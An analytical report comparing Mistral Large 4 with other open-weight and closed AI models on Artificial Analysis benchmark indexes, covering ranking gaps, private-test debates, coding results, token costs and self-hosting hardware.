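|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 |
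| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI | China | 560 billion (25 billion) | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.05 trillion (49 billion) | 26 |
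| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States | 501 billion (23 billion) | 18 |

DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3 tied for first among models with released weights on 27 October, each scoring 32. Xiaomi's and InclusionAI's models were probably also ahead of Large 4 by then, which would put four of the seven Chinese models above it. Kimi K3 is a likely fifth, because Moonshot had an open model ahead of the preview in early October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed.

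It is less clear which models took the other two places. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks models on the Progress Index, which estimates general ability on one continuous scale so that models from different years can be compared. Large 4 is not in its top twelve, which are all Chinese and include five further candidates: GLM-5.3 Flash, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, StepFun's Step 5 Preview and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. However, the two indexes order models differently, since Inkling 2 Small is also missing from the top twelve despite scoring 31 on the Intelligence Index.

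Large 4's deficit is unlikely to be just bad luck. If AA-Briefcase is treated as an ordinary pass-or-fail test, the weighted standard errors of the nine evaluations combine to a standard error of at most 1.7 points for the index and at most 2.4 points for the gap between two models. Large 4 is 2.5 standard errors behind GLM-5.3 and about 1.6 behind Xiaomi's and InclusionAI's models. But a different set of tasks could easily change the order of the models scoring between 30 and 33, or the order of Large 4's preview and release versions, which are one point apart.

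Size doesn't explain the ranking. DeepSeek's model has about half as many parameters as Large 4 and uses a third as many for each token, yet it scores 7 points higher.

### Where Large 4 stands since November

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. Four days later, Maier ranked Large 4 tenth among 23 models. If the earlier count included neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Inkling 2 Small, adding them would be enough to move Large 4 from eighth to tenth.

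Mistral Large 4 has probably fallen further in rank since then. Tencent's Hy4 is second on the Progress Index but isn't among the four highest-scoring models in the Intelligence Index comparison, so Artificial Analysis may have added it later.

According to Maier, Mistral describes Large 4 in the model card as the best open-weight model from the West, though behind the leading Chinese ones. That may have been true in October, when the preview was level with Meta's Muse Spark Open on version 5 of the index. By November it was no longer true on this index, because the American model Inkling 2 Small scored 5 points higher than the release version.

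### Second in coding, eighth overall

Large 4 reportedly came second among open-weight models on the Coding Agent Index. That result has little effect on the Intelligence Index, because coding is only a quarter of it. A 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the size of the rise that Mistral reported after three more weeks of training, adds

$$0.10 \times 13 = 1.3 \text{ points}$$

to the Intelligence Index. On the Coding Agent Index, where Terminal-Bench counts for a third, the same gain adds 4.3 points.

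The 13-point rise on Terminal-Bench may not have added 1.3 points to Large 4's Intelligence Index score, because it comes from the Coding Agent Index run. The Intelligence Index uses a simpler harness, in which the release version reportedly scored 25% and the preview about 27%. If those unconfirmed figures are right, Terminal-Bench lowered the release version's index score by about 0.2 points relative to the preview, and its one-point overall gain came from other evaluations.

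Large 4 scored 25% on Terminal-Bench and 19.7% on FrontierCode, the two coding evaluations, which add 2.5 and 3.0 points to its index. The other seven evaluations account for the remaining 20.5 points, with an average score of about 27%. Replacing the Terminal-Bench score with the 41% from the other harness would raise the index to just under 28, still behind Xiaomi's and InclusionAI's models.

Large 4's coding leads over GLM-5.3 make little difference to its Intelligence Index score. In the results Mistral published, Large 4 is ahead by 1.9 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and 1 point on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which together add about 0.4 points under the index's weights. GLM-5.3 is still 6 points ahead overall, so it must score about 8.5 points higher on average across the evaluations outside coding. To close the gap through coding alone, Large 4 would need to beat GLM-5.3 by about 26 points on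 each coding evaluation.

This doesn't count against Large 4 as a coding model, since a company that wants a model only for programming has no reason to care how well it answers physics questions. But Mistral also described Large 4 as "among the world's most capable open models overall". The other three-quarters of the index matter more to that claim than the coding scores do, and ranking tenth of 23 supports it only modestly.

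### The gap to closed models: 12 points or 26

Artificial Analysis published two figures for how far open-weight models trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on version 5. The gap is 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open and 26 if only released weights count. Both gaps had been much smaller on version 4.3:

| Models counted as open | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Including Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points | 12 points |
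| Released weights only | 12 points | 26 points |

The number 12 appears twice with different meanings, so it is easy to compare the wrong figures. Artificial Analysis reported in its headline that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12. Le Fil IA objects that this comparison includes a model nobody could download yet. For a company choosing a model to run on its own computers on 27 October, the relevant figure was 26. On that day, even Claude Haiku 5.5, with 36, and Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort, with 35, scored higher than every model with released weights.

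Most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit comes from four evaluations:

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | At most 28% | At least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

The 28% is an upper limit because it is the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the highest-scoring open-weight model on FrontierCode. The four differences add up to at least 11 points, so the two models are almost level across the other half of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

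DeepSeek's model is much further behind on scientific work. It scores 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 46 points below Claude Opus 5.5, and this gap alone accounts for about 7 of the 26 points.

The gap between downloadable models and Claude Opus 5.5 shrank from 26 points to 12 when Moonshot released its weights in November. The gap to the best closed model is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new number one on 28 October.

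Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the two best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April, on an earlier version of the index. The growth in the gap from 6 points to 26 therefore reflects changes in both the models and the tests. The October rise from 12 points to 26 came entirely from the redesign.

The redesign may still have uncovered a real difference. When tests are easy enough that two models get nearly everything right, their scores will be close even if one is far more capable, so version 4.3 could have hidden part of the closed models' advantage. The true size of the gap is harder to determine because it depends on which hard tests are chosen and how they are weighted. For example, moving 10% of the index's weight from Terminal-Bench-Science to Terminal-Bench 4.0 would raise Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by about 3 points.

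### The case for private tests, and the objection

Artificial Analysis introduced more private tests to make its index harder to game. Even without leaked answers, a model can do well on a public test because its developer trained it on very similar tasks. As Lambert (2026) notes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, raising scores is expensive, but how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks. Keeping tasks unpublished makes it harder for developers to train for the test instead of the ability it is meant to measure.

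Le Fil IA also raises the objection that outsiders then have to take the evaluator's word that the questions are sound and don't happen to suit one developer's models.

Wrong answer keys are a particular danger in a test made from the hardest questions. Strong models will usually fail a question whose key is wrong, so it looks difficult and stays in. If 3 of CritPt's 70 questions had wrong keys and all stayed in, they would make up 4% of the full set but 7.5% of the 40-question subset. CritPt revised its questions, which lowers this risk, but outsiders can't measure how much remains.

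Le Fil IA suggests that the large losses of open-weight models look like the removal of contamination, meaning points that models earned because they had already seen the answers. The results on individual evaluations give this only limited support. Artificial Analysis found the widest gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed models on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. If leaked answers had been raising the open-weight models' scores, those models should do relatively well on public tests. Greater difficulty is a better explanation for those two gaps.

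Contamination could still have contributed. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but new to the index, so developers may have had little time or reason to train for it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores far higher on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%) than on the private FrontierCode 2.0 (at most 28%). That gap is only weak evidence of leaked answers, because the two benchmarks test different things and Claude Opus 5.5 also scores only 46% on FrontierCode.

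Private tests also don't stay completely secret. To test a closed model, evaluators normally have to send the questions to servers controlled by the model's developer, who could in principle keep the questions unless a contract forbids it. Evaluators can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines.

Making part of a test public can address some of the objection. Artificial Analysis has published a sample of AA-Omniscience questions on Hugging Face and adjusted it so that models get similar results on the public and private sets. Outsiders can check the sample for bad questions and run it themselves. The sample can also reveal contamination, because a model that later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones in training.

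## The comparison with Meta's Muse Spark Open

Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open have stayed within a point of each other on the Intelligence Index, but Large 4 is far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 6 October, nine days before Meta released its model, Mistral described Large 4 as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". Later scores support that claim for coding but not overall.

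### Muse Spark Open and Meta's closed models

Muse Spark Open began as a closed model, Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to open the model's weights, and Meta did so on 15 October after further safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, explains that this training makes the model harder to misuse when it runs without outside safeguards. A company can filter requests to a model it hosts, but not to one running on somebody else's computer.

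Like Large 4, Muse Spark Open can take in a million tokens at once. It accepts audio as well as text and images. Meta ran it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its 816 billion parameters take up 816 GB of the combined 1,024 GB. Large 4 would need 1,050 GB at the same precision, slightly more than the two machines have. Meta's licence lets many developers use the model for free, and the first section describes the limits for larger hosting companies.

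Meta keeps its strongest models closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts the open model with Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that Meta wants to keep proprietary. The table shows the gap between Meta's models on the Intelligence Index. Scores can't be compared across columns because the tests changed.

| Meta model | Weights | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
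|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Closed | – | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Closed | – | 36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 48 | – |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 39 | 25 |

Artificial Analysis published the scores for Wonder and Ember in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and the score for Muse Spark 1.3 in *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*.

Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, the network before its developer trains it to follow instructions and work as an agent. The 9-point gap between them probably comes from that later training, though a difference in reasoning effort could also contribute. This suggests further training could improve Muse Spark Open considerably, as it apparently did for Large 4 on some coding tests.

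### Three readings of the Intelligence Index

The order of the two models changed within about three weeks:

| Reading | Index version | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 4.3 | 38 (preview) | 39 |
| After the redesign of 27 October | 5 | 25 (preview) | 25 |
| After the weights release of 29 October | 5.0.1 | 26 (release version) | 25, from version 5 |

The first reading comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026), another AI-written summary of an ActuIA article. The tie comes from Le Fil IA's summary of the redesign.

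Between the first and last readings, Large 4 went from one point behind Muse Spark Open to one point ahead. One point of this change came from the redesign, since neither model had changed. The other came when the release version replaced the preview, probably because of new training.

Rounding makes this split very uncertain, because each published score can differ from the exact one by up to half a point. The redesign could have helped Large 4 by as much as 3 points relative to Muse Spark Open, or hurt it by up to 1 point. The later gain could be anything from almost nothing to 2 points. Some of that gain may also come from the small revision to version 5.0.1, because the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 rose from 32 to 33 between the two versions without any reported change to the model.

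The redesign helped Large 4 less than its earlier lead over Muse Spark Open in agentic work might suggest. The two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, both involve that kind of work, but most open-weight models scored so low on Terminal-Bench-Science that they have little room to differ. Even a lead of 9% to zero would add only about 1.4 points to the index.

A one-point difference doesn't show which model is better, because the standard error of the difference can be as large as 2.4 points. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces that error less than usual, because the models do well on different tasks.

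### Where each model is stronger

On 19 October, the preview of Large 4 beat Muse Spark Open on five of the index's ten evaluations. Le Fil IA gives the scores for two of them:

| Evaluation | Large 4, preview | Muse Spark Open | Gap | Standard error of the gap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27% | 8% | 19 points | 6.4 points |
| AutomationBench | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 2.7 points |

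Both gaps are at least about three standard errors, so they are very probably real. The 10-point gap on AutomationBench is more certain because that test has about ten times as many tasks. The preview's 27% agrees with the unconfirmed score for the mini-SWE-agent run discussed earlier.

Muse Spark Open was still a point ahead overall, so it must have done better on the other eight evaluations: AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, and the older versions of Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Its average lead across these eight was about 5 points if all ten evaluations had equal weight, or about 4 points if Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench had the same weights as in version 5.

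Muse Spark Open's wins must have been fairly large. The preview won three of the eight benchmarks, so Meta's model won at most five. If the benchmarks were weighted equally, Meta's model needed an average lead of about 8 points or more on those five to come out ahead overall.

Le Fil IA's headline describes Large 4 as ahead on the agent tests, so Muse Spark Open's advantage was probably in answering questions, such as those about science, general knowledge or long documents. Artificial Analysis found that a version of Muse Wonder, one of Meta's closed models, had the highest score of any model on the document test GDP.pdf, which offers a little support for this. But Muse Wonder is a much stronger model, and its strengths may not carry over to Muse Spark Open.

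The same reasoning works for version 5, whose weights Artificial Analysis publishes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench both stayed in the index, so the preview's leads on them were worth

$$0.10 \times 19 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The two models still tied at 25, so Muse Spark Open must have made up the 2.4 points on the other seven evaluations by scoring about 3 points higher on average. One of those seven is FrontierCode, where Large 4 may well have been ahead. If Large 4 led there by 10 points, Muse Spark Open's average lead on the remaining six would be between 5 and 6 points.

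The two models therefore suit different uses, even though their total scores are almost the same. A company that wants an agent to work in a terminal or automate business software has good reason to prefer Large 4. A company that mostly asks questions about documents may be better off with Muse Spark Open, and should compare both on its own files.

### Why Muse Spark Open scores 6% on Terminal-Bench

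The gap is even wider in the Coding Agent Index run of Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Mistral's chart, the release version of Large 4 scores 41% and Muse Spark Open scores 6%. The difference is about 23 of the 66 tasks and more than five standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

The gap on Terminal-Bench also has a large effect on the Coding Agent Index, where Terminal-Bench counts for a third. If Muse Spark Open had matched Large 4 on the other two components, its index would still have been about 36, compared with Large 4's 48.

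Muse Spark Open's low score is hard to understand because Meta describes the model as "built for coding and agentic work". PyTorch calls it "coding-optimized" and lists debugging, long-running tasks and changes across many files among the work Meta trained it on. Terminal-Bench also includes formal proofs and designs for mechanical parts, so some of its tasks may be far from anything in the model's training. That could explain part of the low score, but probably not most of it, since Large 4 was tested on the same unusual tasks.

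A poorly matched harness is also an unlikely cause. Muse Spark Open scored 8% in mini-SWE-agent, the plain harness of the Intelligence Index, and 6% in the Coding Agent Index run, a difference of only three to five successes over three attempts at each task. To explain both scores, both harnesses would have to suit the model badly. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't seem to be a problem for Meta's models in general, since Muse Ember scored 40.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the Intelligence Index. A poor match would be even less likely if the 6% came from Muse Code, Meta's own coding agent, but Mistral's chart doesn't name the harness.

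The harness affects Large 4's score more than Muse Spark Open's. In mini-SWE-agent, which gives both models the same plain tools, the release version of Large 4 reportedly scored 25%. If that unconfirmed figure is right, its lead over Muse Spark Open falls from the 35 points in Mistral's chart to 17, so about half of the lead depends on a harness in which Large 4 does unusually well.

The extra safety training could have hurt Muse Spark Open by making it decline some tasks or give up on them early. The model scored 50% on AutomationBench, so the training evidently doesn't stop it from using tools in general. Running Muse Spark 1.2, the version without this training, on Terminal-Bench in the same harness would show how much difference the training made.

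The most likely explanation is that Muse Spark Open is less reliable over long jobs. On Terminal-Bench, one uncorrected mistake can fail a task that takes hours. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a job right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes about 36% of such jobs, but at 88% it finishes about 8%. A modest difference in per-step reliability can therefore produce a gap like the one between these two models.

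An earlier Muse model had a similar weakness. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 stood out at using tools but ranked near the middle in agentic coding. Muse Ember's much higher score suggests that Meta has since improved its models' agentic coding, though so far only in a closed model.

### Mistral's claim about American and European models

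Large 4's claimed lead over American and European open-weight models looks very different in coding than it does overall. The table includes the three American models from the earlier comparisons. The Terminal-Bench scores come from the Coding Agent Index run, and the FrontierCode scores from Cognition's results.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Intelligence Index, version 5 or 5.0.1 |
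|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, release version | 41% | 19.7% | 26 |
| Muse Spark Open | 6% | – | 25 |
| Beam 1.0 | 3% | 2.9% | 18 |
| Inkling 2 Small | – | – | 31 |

In coding, the claim holds against both American models that have scores. It also holds for the preview, the version Mistral was describing on 6 October. The preview scored 28% on Terminal-Bench, 22 points above Muse Spark Open and 25 above Beam. Even in mini-SWE-agent, where Large 4 has no special advantage, the preview was 19 points ahead of Muse Spark Open. The claim could still fail against Inkling 2 Small, which Mistral's coding charts don't include.

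Large 4 has never significantly outperformed Muse Spark Open on the Intelligence Index. It was first a point behind, then level, then a point ahead. It does significantly outperform Beam, since the 8-point gap is more than three standard errors.

Mistral may have been right on the day it made the claim, because nobody could download Muse Spark Open or Beam yet. Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, an American model from Nvidia that was already available, scored only 9 on version 4.3 of the index, 29 points below the preview. But it is older and has less than a twentieth as many parameters as Large 4, so beating it proves little. Two months before the claim, Meta had announced its plan to open Muse Spark 1.2, so Mistral could have expected a stronger American rival soon.

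The European part of the claim is easier to accept. None of Mistral's charts includes a model from another European developer, but according to Downing's headline of 9 October, independent tests rank Large 4 as the best AI model from outside the US and China, a group that includes both closed and open European models.

Nolan reports that when Mistral published the weights, it made the more modest claim that Large 4 was the best open model built in the West, which requires only a lead of any size. On 29 October, Large 4 led the other Western open models on the Intelligence Index by one point, a margin too small to mean much. The seven open-weight models then ahead of it were all Chinese, so Artificial Analysis had probably not yet listed Inkling 2 Small.

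On 9 November, Maier still called Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China. Inkling 2 Small's 5-point lead contradicts this for general ability. That lead is probably real, since it is about two standard errors by the cautious estimate.

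## Tokens and cost per task

Mistral Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3 and scores almost the same. On the broader Intelligence Index, however, it costs $2.06 per task, and several models score higher at a lower cost.

### How an agent's tokens add up

Mistral's documentation gives three prices for Large 4, each per million tokens: $0.70 for input, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output. Input is everything the harness sends to the model, and output is everything the model writes. Cached input is text that the server has kept from an earlier request and doesn't have to process again, so it costs 90% less. The cost of a task in dollars is

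$$\text{cost} = 0.70\,N + 0.07\,C + 2.10\,O$$

where *N*, *C* and *O* are the millions of tokens of new input, cached input and output.

Agents use a lot of input tokens because the harness resends the whole history of the job at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. After 100 steps the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000 tokens, or 10.1 million. At Large 4's prices, that input costs about $7 without caching, or $0.83 if the server has cached everything except the 2,000 new tokens at each step.

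The discount applies only when the server finds the earlier text in its cache. Artificial Analysis warns that the share of input read from the cache varies a lot with how a provider routes requests, so two companies could pay quite different amounts for the same job.

### Half the tokens of GLM-5.3

Large 4 reportedly used about 8.5 million tokens per task on the Coding Agent Index. If that is 47% fewer than the Chinese model GLM-5.3, then GLM-5.3 used about 16 million. Mistral's chart of scores against tokens also includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. The chart's scale ends at 20 million tokens per task, so none of these models used more than about 2.4 times as many tokens as Large 4.

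A saving of 47% can come from taking only 27% fewer steps, so it doesn't mean that Large 4 did half the work. Each step an agent avoids would have sent the whole history again. In the example above, an agent that finished in 73 steps instead of 100 would send 5.4 million tokens, which is also 47% fewer.

How much money Large 4 saves depends on token prices. If GLM-5.3's tokens cost 47% less on average, the two models would cost the same per task. Caching affects the cost even more, since Large 4's 8.5 million tokens would cost about $0.60 if nearly all were cached input and about $6 if nearly all were new.

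Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731, a smaller predecessor of V4.1 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. That is a fifth of Large 4's input price and about an eighth of its output price. Without caching, a model at those prices could use almost five times as many tokens as Large 4 and still cost less.

### When a lower score is the better buy

Users usually care about the cost per solved task, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks at $2 per attempt and model B solves 35% at $0.50. Each solved task then costs $5 with A and $1.43 with B. If automatic tests can detect failures, the user can also have B retry the tasks it failed. With two attempts, B would solve up to 58% of tasks at an average cost of less than $1 per task, solved or not. The actual share solved would be lower because a model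 tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

The advantage can reverse when a person has to check the work. If a programmer spends $20 worth of time on each attempt, a solved task costs $55 with A and about $59 with B. A, the more expensive model, is then slightly cheaper overall because it wastes less of the programmer's time.

Large 4's own settings involve the same choice. Artificial Analysis lists these results on the Intelligence Index:

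| Version and effort | Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release version, high | 26 | $2.06 | 15.0 minutes |
| Release version, medium | 23 | $1.41 | 11.3 minutes |
| Preview | 25 | $4.21 | 24.9 minutes |

High effort costs 46% more than medium, takes a third longer, and scores 3 points higher. Mistral recommends medium for everyday tasks and high for the hardest ones, which seems reasonable. If a company's tests catch most failures, running tasks at medium effort and retrying the failures at high effort may be cheaper than using high effort throughout.

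The cost per task is a weighted average, so the long jobs count for more than their share of the tasks. For example, suppose an index has 100 long jobs at $8 each and 900 short questions at $0.10 each, and gives the two groups equal weight. The whole run costs $890, or $0.89 per task, but the weighted average is $4.05. The $2.06 figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a short question costs.

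### Why the release version costs less than the preview

When Mistral introduced the preview, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called its running cost its biggest flaw. The model's launch prices were reportedly $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, about twice the current prices.

The share of the saving that comes from lower prices is less certain, because there are two figures for the preview's cost per task. In October it was reportedly $5.54, but Artificial Analysis now lists $4.21. The firm has revised the index since October, which may explain the change. The table splits the fall to $2.06 between lower prices and lower token use, assuming that both preview figures use the launch prices and that the price of cached input also fell by about half.

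| | Starting from $5.54 | Starting from $4.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 63% | 51% |
| Cost after the price cut alone | $2.82 | $2.14 |
| Further fall, from lower token use | 27% | 4% |

The price cut accounts for most of the saving from either starting point, but whether the model itself became more economical depends on which one is used.

An earlier run helps to check these figures. According to Le Fil IA, the preview used 200 million tokens on the full Intelligence Index in October, which cost $1,607. Even if all 200 million were output tokens, they would have cost only $836 at the launch price, so the count must leave out most of the input. If it covers only output, then output made up 52% of the bill and input 48%.

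The release version used 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If that saving also held across the Intelligence Index and spending on input stayed constant, the cost would fall by about 16%, which is between the two estimates of 4% and 27%. The cost would fall by 27% if spending on input also fell by about a quarter, and by only 4% if it rose by about a quarter.

A fall in input is more plausible, since a model that writes less also leaves a shorter history to resend. The 40% fall in time per task also suggests this, because Artificial Analysis calculates that time by dividing output tokens by output speed, although faster servers could explain some of the drop. The question remains open, however, because the $4.21 figure is listed beside the $2.06 figure under the same version of the index, which counts in its favor.

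A new discount for cached input probably contributed little to the lower bill. For its price comparisons, Artificial Analysis assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. At that ratio, a million tokens cost $0.40 at Large 4's current prices. They would have cost $1.64 if the preview had charged full price for cached input, and the price change alone would have cut the cost by 76%, more than either observed fall. The preview therefore probably had a discount already, though it may have been smaller than 90%.

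### The October comparison with Meta

In the same October comparison, a full run of the index cost $1,183 with Muse Spark Open, $424 less than with the preview of Large 4. Meta's model scored one point higher and used 110 million tokens, compared with the preview's 200 million.

The $1,607 bill for Large 4 is based on the launch price. Mistral was advertising a discount at the time, which ActuIA calculated would reduce the bill to about $804. That is about a third less than the bill for Muse Spark Open, even though Large 4 used far more tokens.

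The discount halved the bill, which would bring the reported launch prices down to $0.68 and $2.09, within two cents of what Mistral charges now. A developer who paid the discounted price in October therefore saw almost no price cut when the release version came out, and benefits only from its lower token use.

### Models that score higher for less

Large 4's cost per task looks high beside some closed models. Artificial Analysis published the costs of several when it introduced version 5 of the index:

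| Model and effort | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Mistral Large 4, high | 26 | $2.06 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium | 23 | $1.41 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scores more than twice as high as Large 4 and costs 38% less per task. Claude Opus 5.5 is the most expensive model in the table at max effort, but at low effort it beats Large 4 by 9 points for less than half the cost. The small revisions to the index since then are unlikely to explain differences this large.

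Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reportedly also cost less per task than Large 4. They score 33 and 30, respectively. DeepSeek's model has an obvious advantage because it has only a third as many active parameters as Large 4. Xiaomi's has almost as many, so most of its advantage would have to come from a lower price per token or from using fewer tokens.

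These results don't contradict Mistral's claim about token efficiency, which compares Large 4 with GLM-5.3 on coding. But a company that pays by the token can get better results on general work for less money from other models. Competition between hosting companies might lower Large 4's price, although its licence requires them to get Mistral's permission before hosting the model.

### Running Large 4 on one's own machines

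A company that downloads the weights and runs the model itself pays for hardware, electricity and staff rather than per token, and most of these cost the same whether the model is busy or idle. Artificial Analysis states that its cost figures for coding agents are not meant to include infrastructure, engineering or supervision.

Memory is the main requirement, at least 1,050 GB if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. Developers can compress a model by storing its parameters in fewer bits, which loses some precision. Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, publishes several compressed versions of Large 4:

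| Precision | Parameters alone, calculated | Size of the files | Total memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,050 GB | 1,100 GB | 1,200 GB |
| 4-bit | 525 GB | – | 630 GB |
| 2-bit | 263 GB | 378 GB | 310–390 GB |
| 1-bit | 131 GB | 223 GB | 256–270 GB |

The smallest files, labeled "1-bit", are 223 GB. They are larger than the calculation suggests because they store an average of 1.7 bits per parameter.

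The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory and its newer B200 has 192 GB, according to Thunder Compute, a chip rental company. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, so the 8-bit weights would fit with almost no room for working memory. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB, which leaves more than 400 GB. Eight H200s are enough for the model's 675-billion-parameter predecessor, Mistral Large 3, according to Mistral's instructions for that model.

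Mistral also offers a 4-bit version, which needs roughly half as much memory. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) recommends it for companies with several of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

The 1-bit version fits on a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory. Unsloth reports that it keeps 91% of the original's "top-1 accuracy", a measure based on the model's most likely next token. It wouldn't necessarily keep 91% of a benchmark score, because small errors add up over a long job. The published benchmark scores may not apply to a heavily compressed version, so it is worth testing that version before using it for coding.

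Whether a company saves money by running its own server instead of using the API depends mostly on how busy the server is. Suppose a suitable server costs $40 an hour. At the API's $2.06 per task, the server has to complete more than 19 comparable tasks an hour to be cheaper. If each task takes 15 minutes, as it does through the API, the server must work on about five at once, day and night. If programmers use it only 40 hours a week but the company pays for all 168, it must handle about 20 at once during those hours.
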